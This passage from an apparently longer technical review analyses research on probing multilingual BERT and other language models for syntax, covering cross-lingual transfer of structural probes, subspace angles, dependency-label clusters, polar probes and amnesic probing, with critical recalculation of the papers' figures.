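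Scores were higher in the five languages that Chi and colleagues count as Western European (Czech, English, French, German and Spanish). The paper reports an average difference of 9.3 UUAS points, although the scores in its main table give 8.7. These languages also scored higher on DSpr., the rank correlation of distances, but their gain over the baselines on that measure was slightly smaller than the other six languages' gain. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that mBERT encodes the syntax of these five languages better.

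### How much carries over

Probes could work well in all eleven languages even if each language had its own unrelated subspace. To test whether the languages share a subspace, Chi and colleagues trained the probe in four ways and evaluated each version on the same languages.

| Training data for the probe | UUAS | Gain over baseline | DSpr. | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test language | 76.8 | 22.0 | 0.824 | 0.175 |
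| The best single other language | 68.5 | 13.7 | 0.777 | 0.128 |
| All ten other languages | 70.4 | 15.5 | 0.786 | 0.137 |
| All eleven languages | 74.1 | 19.2 | 0.804 | 0.156 |

The second and third rows are the important ones, because these probes never received a tree in the test language. If syntax in French used different directions from syntax in Spanish, a matrix trained on French would discard the information needed for Spanish trees. The share of the gain that carries over is

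(score with another language − baseline) / (score with the test language − baseline)

With the best other language, this is 13.7/22.0, or 62%. The average hides large differences.

| Test language | Best other language | Gain with its own probe | Gain with the other probe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | French | 24.1 | 20.4 | 85% |
| Latvian | Czech | 24.1 | 20.2 | 84% |
| Arabic | Czech | 15.7 | 11.5 | 73% |
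| Indonesian | French | 19.1 | 13.8 | 72% |
| Finnish | Czech | 21.4 | 14.9 | 70% |
| Czech | German | 26.4 | 17.4 | 66% |
| French | Spanish | 20.1 | 13.1 | 65% |
| German | English | 28.1 | 15.6 | 56% |
| Farsi | Czech | 18.0 | 8.7 | 48% |
| English | French | 22.6 | 8.0 | 35% |
| Chinese | English | 22.1 | 6.9 | 31% |

Chinese is the least surprising exception. English is more surprising, since French and German are close relatives and a probe trained on English does well on both. The treebanks may partly explain this. The English treebank consists of web text such as reviews and blog posts, and a probe trained on more formal writing in any language could do poorly on it. Czech is the best source for four languages, including unrelated ones like Arabic and Finnish, possibly because its treebank is unusually large.

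Chi and colleagues chose the best source language after seeing the results, so the 62% figure is somewhat optimistic. Of the 110 pairs of different source and test languages, 22 score below the stronger baseline on UUAS, including seven with probes trained on Chinese. This comparison is strict, though, because the random model's probe was presumably trained on trees in the test language. On DSpr., only eight pairs fall below the baseline, and all eight involve Chinese. The overall arrangement of a sentence therefore seems to transfer more reliably than the exact links between words.

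Training on all ten other languages avoids having to choose a source language afterwards and also works better, with 70% of the gain carrying over. English benefits most, rising from 35% to 51%. This is the study's best evidence for a subspace that isn't tied to a particular pair of related languages. Chinese stays at 32%, so more varied training data doesn't make up for whatever makes Chinese different.

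Training on all eleven languages recovers 87% of the gain, but this is weaker evidence of sharing. The probe is trained on trees from the test language, and with enough dimensions it could include some directions that only one language uses. The remaining 13% is more informative because it suggests that a single matrix involves a compromise, even with training data from every language.

Shared word pieces could still be helping the probe transfer between languages. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from deeper sharing for every pair of languages. But some of their results are hard to explain by shared vocabulary. Arabic and Farsi are both written in Arabic script, yet a probe trained on Czech does better on each of them than a probe trained on the other. The Fake-English experiments also suggest that shared word pieces aren't the whole explanation, although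 K and colleagues didn't probe their models for trees.

### Angles between subspaces

Transfer is an indirect test of whether two probes use the same directions. Chi and colleagues also compared the subspaces geometrically, using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until no directions are left.

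The floor and a wall of a room are both two-dimensional. They share the line where they meet, so the first angle is 0°. The remaining directions, straight across the floor and straight up the wall, are 90° apart, so the average is 45°, or 0.785 radians. The average is 0 for identical subspaces and 90°, or 1.571 radians, for completely perpendicular ones.

In practice, one chooses perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and puts them in the columns of two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂. The angles then come from

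cos θₘ = the m-th largest singular value of Q₁ᵀQ₂

For mBERT, the average angle between subspaces ranged from 0.936 radians (54°) for Spanish and French to 1.083 (62°) for Czech and Chinese. The paper gives no chance level, but by random-matrix theory, two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have an average angle of about 1.20 radians. If the probes had about 128 dimensions, even the Czech and Chinese subspaces are closer than chance, but the Spanish and French ones are still far from identical.

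The average angle may understate the overlap that matters, because it counts all directions equally, while a structural probe stretches some directions much more than others. Two probes could share the few directions that determine most of the distances and differ in many that hardly affect them. This would explain how a French probe can recover 85% of the gain in Spanish even though the two subspaces are 54° apart on average.

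Chi and colleagues then checked whether probes transfer better between languages with closer subspaces. For each test language, they ranked the source languages by transfer score and by angle, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation averaged 0.78 with UUAS and 0.82 with DSpr. According to the main text, they ranked only the other languages, but according to an appendix caption, they included the test language too. Including it automatically raises the correlation, because its angle to itself is zero and its own probe always does best. Recalculated from the published angles and scores, the UUAS average is 0.79 with the test language and 0.72 without it.

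A correlation of 0.72 is still substantial, but it varies greatly between languages, from 0.93 for English to about 0.2 for Chinese. Czech has the largest angle with Chinese but is its second-best source for transfer. Angles also can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other, since the angle is the same both ways. The Spanish and Arabic subspaces are 1.015 radians apart, but a probe trained on Spanish beats the Arabic baseline by 10 points, while one trained on Arabic falls 3 points short of the Spanish baseline. The quality and size of the training data, or the difficulty of the test sentences, must matter as well.

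### Adjectives before and after the noun

Languages might share a subspace only for the constructions they have in common. French is a good test case because some adjectives come before the noun ("petit chat") and others after it ("chat mignon"). Chi and colleagues trained probes on languages that nearly always use one order and measured how many French adjectives the probes linked to the right noun.

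| Probes trained on | French adjectives before the noun | French adjectives after the noun |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective-first languages (six) | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Noun-first languages (three) | 86.6% | 88.1% |

On average, probes trained on adjective-first languages did slightly better on the unfamiliar order than on the familiar one. The Chinese, Czech, Finnish and Latvian probes showed this pattern, while the German and English probes did slightly better on the familiar order. The researchers conclude that the subspace generalises across both orders. Farsi, one of the noun-first languages, puts 9.6% of its adjectives before the noun, so it misses the paper's 95% cut-off for a dominant order, but leaving it out barely changes the averages.

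The paper also states that 69.8% of French adjectives come before the noun, but this seems to be the share that come after it. In the same French treebank, 13,979 of the 20,067 adjectives that modify another word (70%) follow it, according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the paper scores the two positions separately.

The average distance between a French adjective and the word it modifies, given on the same statistics page, matters more. It is only 1.24 words, so at least three-quarters of the pairs must be direct neighbours, since any other pair is at least two words apart. Structural probes tend to link nearby words, and their distances have no direction, so a probe could link most of these adjectives correctly in either order with little information about adjectives. The test rules out a probe that depends on one order,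 but it is only weak evidence that the subspace encodes a general adjective relation. A harder test would use adjectives separated from their nouns by several words.

### Rotating one language onto another

Chi and colleagues needed languages with both large treebanks and mBERT training text, and they acknowledge that the resulting sample isn't representative of the world's languages. Seven of the eleven are Indo-European. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) later added Basque and Slovene in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, using a method that can distinguish identical directions from merely similar geometry.

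They replaced the probe's matrix B with two parts:

distance² = ‖d ⊙ Vᵀ(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

V is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the vectors without changing any lengths or angles. The vector d then stretches or shrinks each new coordinate, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. This form can produce any distances that B can, because any square matrix is a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and the final rotation doesn't affect distances.

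Languages can share either part, which gives three settings. In the first, each language has its own V and d. In the second, all languages share d but each has its own V. In the third, they share both, so every language must use the same directions. The probes used layer 7 of mBERT and 4,000 sentences per language.

| Language | DSpr., everything separate | Change when sharing d | Change when sharing d and V |
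|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Finnish | 0.788 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
| French | 0.856 | −0.002 | −0.006 |
| Slovene | 0.857 | +0.001 | −0.006 |
| Spanish | 0.858 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Indonesian | 0.841 | −0.003 | −0.013 |
| Arabic | 0.838 | −0.001 | −0.027 |
| Basque | 0.769 | +0.001 | −0.032 |
| Chinese | 0.830 | 0.000 | −0.039 |

The last column agrees well with the earlier study. Sharing all directions reduces performance very little for the European languages other than Basque, and most for Chinese. The loss is closely related to how much a language differs from English in a database of grammatical features, and less closely to the size of its Wikipedia. The two explanations are hard to separate because there are only nine languages and European ones make up so much of mBERT's training text.

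Limisiewicz and Mareček interpret the middle column as a sign that the languages' representations are isomorphic, meaning that a rotation can turn one into another. The result supports only a weaker claim, because when each language has its own V, the probe can rotate any set of directions onto any other. Sharing d only requires that the languages use about the same number of directions with about the same strengths. Trees of similar size and shape could produce this match even if subjects in one language didn't line up with subjects in another.

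A parsing experiment shows when separate rotations are useful. The researchers trained a probe on eight languages plus some sentences from a ninth, then measured how many words in the ninth it attached to the correct head.

| Sentences added | Chinese, shared V | Chinese, own V | Basque, shared V | Basque, own V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9 | 34.4 | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 50.3 | 60.2 | 56.1 |
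| 1,000 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 66.0 |

With no Chinese sentences to train on, the probe can't learn a rotation specific to Chinese, so it does much better with the directions shared across languages, but after training on a thousand Chinese sentences it does better with a separate rotation. The shared subspace is thus a good approximation for Chinese syntax, but the approximation doesn't improve much with more data, presumably because some of the relevant directions are different in Chinese.

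### Sharing in newer models

Probes can find the same directions in two languages without showing that the model relies on them in both. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested that reliance more directly, in fifteen languages and four language models. The researchers located the subspace that a model uses for a construction in one language, then tested whether intervening on it also had an effect in another. They studied number agreement between subject and verb, gender agreement of pronouns, and questions like "What did she eat?", where "what" is the object of "eat".

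For all three constructions, they found that the models reuse shared mechanisms instead of having one for each language. Transfer centred on "hubs", languages grammatically similar to many of the others. The angles in mBERT have a similar pattern. French and Spanish are the closest to the other languages on average, at 1.00 radians, and Chinese is the furthest, at 1.06. But which languages are hubs depends on the languages in the study. Spanish and French have several relatives among the eleven that Chi and colleagues tested, and Chinese has none, so a sample with more East and Southeast Asian languages might well have a different centre.

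## Grammatical relations as directions in the shared subspace

A structural probe's distances don't distinguish a verb's link to its subject from its link to its object. Chi and colleagues looked for this information in the direction from one linked word's vector to the other's. They reported that links of the same grammatical type cluster together in mBERT's syntactic subspace, both within and across languages, although the probe's training data contained no grammatical labels.

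### From distance to direction

For each link in a tree, the researchers computed the difference vector

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

B is the structural probe's matrix, and the two h's are mBERT's vectors for the head and its dependent. Training pushes the squared distance between linked words towards 1, so every difference vector should have a length of about 1, whatever the type of link. The difference vectors for subjects and objects must then differ mainly in direction. In practice, the lengths vary somewhat, as Coenen and colleagues found in English BERT.

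In the earlier example, "the cat sleeps", "sleeps" was at (0,0), "cat" at (0,−1) and "the" at (1,−1). The subject's difference vector is (0,0) − (0,−1) = (0,1), and the article's is (0,−1) − (1,−1) = (−1,0). Suppose that in "the dog barks", "barks" is at (0,0), "dog" at (1,0) and "the" at (1,1). These positions also give the correct tree distances, but the subject's vector is now (−1,0), the same as the article's in the first sentence. Correct distances therefore don't guarantee that subjects in different sentences have similar difference vectors, so any such similarity would be an additional regularity in mBERT's vectors.

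Subtraction also cancels the shift that Pires and colleagues found between the vectors of different languages, which makes it easier for English and French links to occupy the same place.

### Drawing 32 dimensions in two

Chi and colleagues limited the subspace to 32 dimensions for this analysis, partly to filter out more non-syntactic information. They then drew the difference vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. For every point xᵢ, t-SNE gives the other points weights that fall off with distance:

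pⱼ|ᵢ ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

It adjusts σᵢ so that each point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. In the drawing, it measures the closeness of two points yᵢ and yⱼ by

qᵢⱼ ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

The algorithm moves the points until the two sets of closeness values match as well as possible. Nearby points tend to stay together, but cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters mean little. Some settings can produce clumps from random data. A t-SNE cluster therefore suggests that a group of links have similar vectors, but it doesn't show what direction they share or how far they are from another group.

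The main picture shows 100,000 difference vectors from all eleven languages, coloured by UD label and projected with one matrix trained on all eleven languages. It leaves out punctuation and covers the eleven most common remaining types of link, which account for 79% of the links in the data. In two further pictures, the researchers projected French links into a subspace learned from English trees, and Spanish links into one learned from the other ten languages. The clusters still largely matched the labels, so they don't depend on training the probe on trees in the same language.

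### Clusters and UD labels

The table describes the clusters that Chi and colleagues discuss. An oblique is a noun phrase that adds something like a time or place to a verb. An expletive is a pronoun without a meaning of its own.

| Dependent | Example | Treatment in UD | Position in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, object | "Maria" and "Google" in "Maria praised Google" | different labels | separate clusters |
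| Indirect object | "her" in "he gave her a book" | its own label | with objects |
| Oblique | "May" in "in May she left" or "she left in May" | one label | with subjects near the start of a sentence, otherwise with objects |
| Adjective | "domestiques" in French "applications domestiques" | one label | separate clusters before and after the noun |
| Determiner | "the", "a", "this" | one label | separate clusters for definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives |
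| Negation | "not" | same label as other adverbs | its own cluster |
| Relative pronoun, subordinating marker | "who" in "the man who is hungry", "that" in "I know that she saw me" | different labels | together |
| Expletive | "it" in "it is cold" | its own label | its own cluster |

Many clusters contain several languages. Prepositions that mark a genitive, such as "of" in English and "de" in Spanish, share a cluster with their Latvian counterpart. The definite articles "the", "la" and "der" also cluster together, so identical spelling can't fully explain the clusters. Similar meaning still could, since mBERT's vectors for translated words tend to be alike.

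Some departures from UD make grammatical sense. UD gave negation its own label in version 1 and dropped it in version 2, so the negation cluster matches the older standard. "Who" and "that" both introduce a subordinate clause, a similarity that UD's labels don't show because "who" is also the subject of its clause. (The paper presents both examples as relative clauses, but "that she saw me" is not one.)

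Other departures look like effects of word order. An adjective modifies a noun in the same way whether it comes before or after it, and "May" gives the time of leaving wherever it appears. These splits are compatible with the earlier finding that structural probes link French adjectives to their nouns about equally well in both orders, since distance doesn't depend on the direction of a difference vector.

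Definite articles at the start of a sentence also cluster separately from other definite articles. Capitalisation, rather than their position, could explain this, because the researchers used a version of mBERT that preserves capital letters and has separate vocabulary entries for "The" and "the".

The behaviour of obliques raises doubt about whether mBERT separates subjects from objects by grammatical relation alone. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that mBERT sorts noun phrases into those before the verb and those after it. If so, subjects and objects may be separated partly because subjects usually come first in most of the eleven languages. Farsi would be a good test because its objects also usually come before the verb, but neither the paper nor the post reports where Farsi objects fall in the subspace.

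### How much comes from the probe

Chi and colleagues drew a similar picture for the baseline version of mBERT, which has random attention layers and trained word-piece vectors. Its clusters mostly contained a single word, such as one for English "for" and another for French "pour". Links with the same function in the two languages overlapped little. So trained word-piece vectors are enough to produce some clusters, but the layers above them must also be trained for the clusters to span languages.

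In another comparison, they replaced the structural probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and uses no trees. They reduced the difference vectors to 32 dimensions with PCA, then drew them with t-SNE as before. The major groups remained, but subjects and objects overlapped, adjectives after the noun split up by language, and several small groups each contained only one language, such as Chinese or Arabic.

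Much of the structure is therefore present in mBERT's vectors before any training on syntax trees, but the probe separates subjects and objects more clearly. The way the probe is trained may explain this. A verb's subject and object are two links apart in the tree, so their difference vectors should be perpendicular, as in Coenen and colleagues' construction. The probe isn't given the labels "subject" and "object", but it is trained to separate dependents of the same verb. Clauses rarely have two subjects, so the probe can give all subjects a similar direction with little error, while giving subjects and objects a similar direction would make many distances wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because indirect objects also share a verb with direct objects and still cluster with them. Indirect objects are much rarer, though, so they affect training less.

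When the researchers used PCA instead of t-SNE for the final two-dimensional plot, they saw no clear pattern. That isn't strong evidence against the clusters, because a two-dimensional PCA projection can't show a dozen roughly perpendicular directions. They also varied t-SNE's perplexity from 5 to 50 and found clusters that matched the labels across languages at every setting.

These checks make it unlikely that t-SNE created the clusters, but the researchers acknowledge that their analysis is qualitative. They judged the overlap with UD by eye and left measuring it to future work. UD supplied both the trees used to train the probe and the pairs of words in the picture, so they go slightly too far in describing the result as a view of mBERT's "own" representation of dependency labels. They concede in a footnote to the Stanford AI Lab post that the analysis assumes BERT would link the same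 pairs of words as UD does.

### Categories without labels

Around the same time, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, developed a way to measure this kind of agreement. They trained a probe only to decide whether two words in an English sentence are linked. Inside the probe, however, were 32 unnamed classes, and a high score for any of them counted as a "yes":

P(linked) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ · x))

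Here x represents the word pair, wᵢ contains the weights of class i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. Two extra terms in the training loss favored using many classes overall but assigning a high probability to just one for each pair. The researchers then compared the classes with UD labels.

Their agreement score combines precision and recall, each averaged over links. A link's precision is the share of links in its class that have the same UD label, and its recall is the share of links with its UD label that are in the same class.

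| Vectors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, word pieces only | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| BERT-large | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| ELMo | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| mBERT | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, probe trained on UD labels | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Putting all links in one class would also score 0.11. mBERT's categories clearly agree with UD more than that, but much less than a probe trained on the labels can. mBERT's high score isn't very robust either. When the links were undirected, it scored only 0.21, against 0.25 for BERT-base.

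The classes found in BERT-large also differ from the clusters of Chi and colleagues. Subjects, objects and obliques tended to be in the same classes. Determiners, adjectives and other words that come before their noun also tended to be grouped together, while relative clauses and other modifiers after the noun formed another group. Word order appears to matter here too, but not for separating subjects from objects.

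The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different models and a probe that only has to detect links may not need to distinguish a verb's subject from its object. Michael and colleagues describe their method as having high specificity but low power, so it can easily miss categories that are present in the vectors. A low score is therefore weak evidence that UD-like categories are absent. But the gap between 0.35 and 0.84 is a good reason not to assume that a model groups links by label on its own just because a probe predicts the labels accurately.

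### What counts as a subject

The picture by Chi and colleagues can't show whether its subject cluster reflects the grammatical category of subject or a property that subjects usually have, such as coming first or doing the action. Papadimitriou, Chi and colleagues examined this in 24 languages in *Deep Subjecthood* (2021). For each language and each layer of mBERT, they trained a small classifier to distinguish subjects of transitive verbs ("lawyer" in "the lawyer chased the dog") from objects ("dog"). Each training set had 1,012 nouns of each kind.

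Accuracy peaked around layers 7 to 10 and exceeded 90% for most languages. When the researchers tested each layer-10 classifier on the other languages, average accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. mBERT therefore represents the difference between subjects and objects similarly in many languages.

They then tested the classifiers on intransitive subjects, such as "the lawyer" in "the lawyer laughed", which were not in the training data. Languages differ in how they mark these subjects. English uses "she" in both "she laughed" and "she chased him", but Basque gives the subject of "laughed" the same case as an object. Linguists call this pattern "ergative", and Hindi and Urdu follow it in some constructions.

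Most classifiers labelled intransitive subjects as subjects, but those trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu did so less often, even when tested on other languages. This is impressive because the classifiers were trained only on transitive sentences, which don't show how a language treats intransitive subjects. However, the evidence is limited. Only three languages were at least partly ergative, and their classifiers didn't learn a fully ergative system. Classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which aren't ergative, also labelled intransitive subjects as subjects less often.

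Passive sentences help separate a noun's grammatical relation from its role in the event. In "the lawyer was chased by a cat", the lawyer is the grammatical subject and comes before the verb, but is being chased. The classifiers gave mixed results for such nouns. If they relied only on grammar or on position before the verb, they would have classified these nouns as subjects, so they must also be using something related to the noun's role.

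Animate nouns, such as those for people and animals, were also more likely to be classified as subjects. Animacy increased the probability by 16% after accounting for grammatical role, and case had a similar effect. Papadimitriou and colleagues argue that mBERT represents subjecthood as a matter of degree, as some linguists describe it. The classifiers seem to use a mixture of clues, but they may have combined features that mBERT itself keeps separate. Since people and animals are often the ones acting, animacy may also explain part of the transfer between languages.

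### Labels from a single word

A difference vector includes the dependent's own vector, and that alone may be enough to identify many relations. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, built a probe called DepProbe that relies on this. It uses a structural probe to link the words, but predicts each word's label from that word's vector, without looking at the head:

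p(label of word i) = softmax(L hᵢ)

L is a learned matrix. The word most likely to be the root becomes the root of the tree, and all links point away from it. This gives a complete, labeled, directed tree using only linear maps and frozen vectors.

On English, 86% of the labels predicted from layer 7 of mBERT were correct. Across treebanks in 13 languages, DepProbe assigned both the right head and the right label to an average of 60% of words, a measure called the labelled attachment score (LAS). A parser built by fine-tuning mBERT scored 88%, but it trained 183 million parameters, compared with DepProbe's 127,000. The probe was most accurate on labels for small, closed sets of words, such as determiners and prepositions, and less accurate on labels for whole clauses. It also identified many subjects, which are too varied to recognise from a list of typical words.

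The success of this method makes the clusters in the difference vectors harder to interpret. If "the" can be labelled as a determiner from its own vector, a cluster of definite articles doesn't show that mBERT represents the relation between an article and its noun. Chi and colleagues could have tested this by plotting the dependents' vectors alone and checking whether the same clusters appeared. Subjects and objects are more interesting because the same noun can be either, but mBERT could still store this information in the noun's own vector rather than in the difference between the noun and its head.

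### The polar probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, tested the idea of grammatical directions more explicitly. Their polar probe also uses a single matrix B, but two losses determine it. The first is the structural probe's loss on distances. The second compares pairs of links, with difference vectors u and w after projection:

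loss = (cos(u, w) − 1)² if the two links have the same label

loss = cos(u, w)² if they have different labels

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The loss is zero when links with the same label point in the same direction and links with different labels are perpendicular. After training, the researchers compute an average vector for each label. To label a new link, the probe finds the average vector whose line is closest in angle to the link's vector and assigns its label. If the link's vector points the same way as that average vector, the first of the two words is the head, and if it points the opposite way, the second is. The probe therefore uses distance to determine whether two words are linked and angle to determine the type and direction of the link.

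They tested how well angles distinguish labels in English, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The score below is the chance that two links with the same label are closer in angle than two links with different labels.

| Projection | Score |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| None (the model's own vectors) | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on a random model | 50% |

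The third row is the most relevant to Chi and colleagues' work, because their clusters also came from a structural probe trained without labels. The 74% in that row indicates that links with the same label tend to point in similar directions. But on this measure, the labels are harder to distinguish after projection onto the syntactic subspace than in the original vectors.

The structural probe's loss again suggests a reason, because it requires some links with the same label to point in different directions. In "the big black cat", both adjectives depend on "cat", so the tree distance between them is 2 and their difference vectors from "cat" should be perpendicular. If those vectors had the same direction and length, "big" and "black" would be at the same point. In such cases, the polar probe can't perfectly satisfy both of its losses.

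The low score is compatible with the t-SNE clusters. Adjectives could form two tight clusters in different directions, which would look clear in the plot but lower the average similarity between adjectives. A label may therefore correspond to several directions, as the splits among adjectives and determiners suggested.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe recovered the unlabelled tree about as well as the structural probe. Its labelled attachment score was 70.2% on BERT-large, 62.9% on Llama and 60.6% on Mistral. This shows that one linear map can place links at consistent distances and angles. Because the map was trained on labels to do this, the result doesn't show that the original vectors are arranged as consistently. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs (2026)* extends the approach from syntax to meaning.

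### How universal are the relations?

The word "universal" in the title of Chi and colleagues' paper could refer only to Universal Dependencies. But they also claim in the abstract that multilingual models learn "certain linguistic universals", which suggests properties shared by human languages in general.

Their sample is mostly Indo-European, so it can't support such a broad claim. Because UD applies the same labels to every language, a shared colour in the picture shows only that annotators gave two links the same label. People can still disagree about whether a Chinese subject and a Spanish one belong to the same category.

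Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) later studied 24 languages in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT* and found that the relations are similar across languages but vary with each language's grammar. They used difference vectors without projecting them into a syntactic subspace. A linear classifier could identify the relations, most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but it did less well on Turkish, Hebrew, Estonian, Finnish, Korean and Chinese. When the researchers compared the whole distribution of labelled vectors between languages, English was closer to Spanish than to Japanese, for instance in its objects and auxiliary verbs.

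These distances correlated at 0.80 with the differences linguists find when they compare languages on a fixed list of grammatical properties. The correlation was 0.72 at layer 0 and 0.68 in a model with untrained layers, so word-piece vectors and the treebanks probably account for much of it. Still, the higher correlation of 0.80 suggests that mBERT's representation of a relation depends partly on the language.

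"Cross-lingual" would be a more accurate description than "universal". mBERT represents subjects similarly enough across many languages for a classifier to transfer between them, but what counts as a typical subject also depends on the language, as the Basque, Hindi and Urdu classifiers indicate.

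## Does the model use the structure that probes find?

A classifier can identify subjects from mBERT's vectors in many languages, but mBERT doesn't necessarily use this information to predict words. Suppose a word's vector at the last layer contained only two numbers. The first recorded whether the word was a subject, and the output layer multiplied it by zero. A probe could then find every subject, but changing the first number would never change a prediction. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't show how BERT uses a pattern, and the same limit applies to the shared subspace and the clusters that Chi and colleagues found.

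A vector could plausibly contain information that the model doesn't use. If a vector identifies a word, it also reveals the word's usual part of speech, whether or not anything later in the model depends on it. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and check whether its predictions change.

### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Attention weights are part of BERT's own computation, so they might seem better evidence of use than a separately trained probe. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 attention heads in BERT-base without training a classifier on them. For each word, the paper identified the other word to which a head gave the most weight and checked whether the treebank linked the two. The baseline always chose the word a fixed distance away, such as the next word.

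| Relation | Example | Best attention head (%) | Best fixed position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "dog" in "the dog" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "praised" and "Google" in "Maria praised Google" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "praised" in "she was praised" | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | "in" and "garden" in "in the garden" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | "Maria" and "praised" in "Maria praised Google" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
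| Noun modifying a noun | "bank" and "deposit" in "bank deposit" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some attention heads match one relation very closely, but none matches the whole tree. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the weights from all 144 attention heads to measure what they capture together. The probe found the correct syntactic head for 61% of words, and for 77% when it could also use context-free word vectors to decide which attention heads to rely on. A baseline with only the word vectors and the distance between words reached 58%. The probe that used both word vectors and attention weights reached only 30% when the attention weights came from a BERT with random layers.

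Observing what an attention head attends to doesn't show that BERT uses it, because later layers may make little use of what the head adds to a word's vector. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the marker that separates two texts. The attention head for direct objects, for instance, mostly attends to this marker when the current word isn't a noun. The researchers calculated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the marker would have very little effect on BERT's training loss. They suspect that attending to the marker is a way for a head to do nothing.

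A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. The researchers reported these calculations by type of token and not for the grammatical attention heads, so the results don't show how much BERT depends on the head for direct objects. They also cite work by others who removed many of BERT's heads without much loss of performance. The researchers still consider a head that has learned a grammatical relation an important finding, even if the model doesn't always use it. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody takes the match between a head and a relation as an explanation of BERT's predictions.

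### Removing a property from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a property from BERT-base's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They started by training a linear classifier for the property. If the classifier relies on a single direction w, removing that direction from a vector h gives

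h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), then h′ = (−0.5, 0.5) and w · h′ = 0. The product is 0 for every word, so the classifier can no longer tell words apart. With several labels, the procedure removes one direction per label. But a new classifier may still find the same property in other directions. The researchers therefore trained another classifier on the cleaned vectors, removed its directions, and repeated this until no linear classifier did more than a point better than always guessing the most common label.

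Removing so many directions from a vector could harm BERT's predictions whatever those directions contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for masked words, which BERT predicted correctly 57 to 58% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Share of most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
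|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | 11.4 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 78.3 | 13.2 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Entity types | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The researchers conclude that dependency labels, parts of speech and entity types are all important for word prediction. The evidence is good for parts of speech, because removing them harms prediction far more than removing random directions does. It is fairly good for entity types but very weak for dependency labels. To remove dependency labels, the procedure took out 820 directions, some of which must overlap because BERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions. This leaves nothing in the vector, and random removal does exactly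 the same damage. When the words were visible instead of masked, the procedure removed 738 directions and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing random directions lowered it to 12.3%.

Another control was meant to show that the procedure removed only the intended property. The researchers gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the output layer. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on masked words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. But the intact BERT never received the hidden word's part of speech, so the added labels could make up for other information that the procedure had removed. A fairer comparison would give the same labels to a model with intact vectors.

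Part-of-speech information matters mostly for predicting function words. After it was removed, accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, and on determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, predicting "rotate" instead of "and" in one case. The larger drop for function words makes sense because knowing that a masked word is a conjunction leaves few options, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

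### How well does probe accuracy predict use?

Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that probes can read but BERT doesn't seem to need at its last layer. With visible words, probes identified them with 83 to 85% accuracy, yet removing this information from the last layer's vectors slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2% for phrase starts and 94.3% for phrase ends. Only the output layer could still use those vectors. Removing information about phrase ends from earlier layers harmed masked-word prediction more, most of all at layer 6, so BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer.

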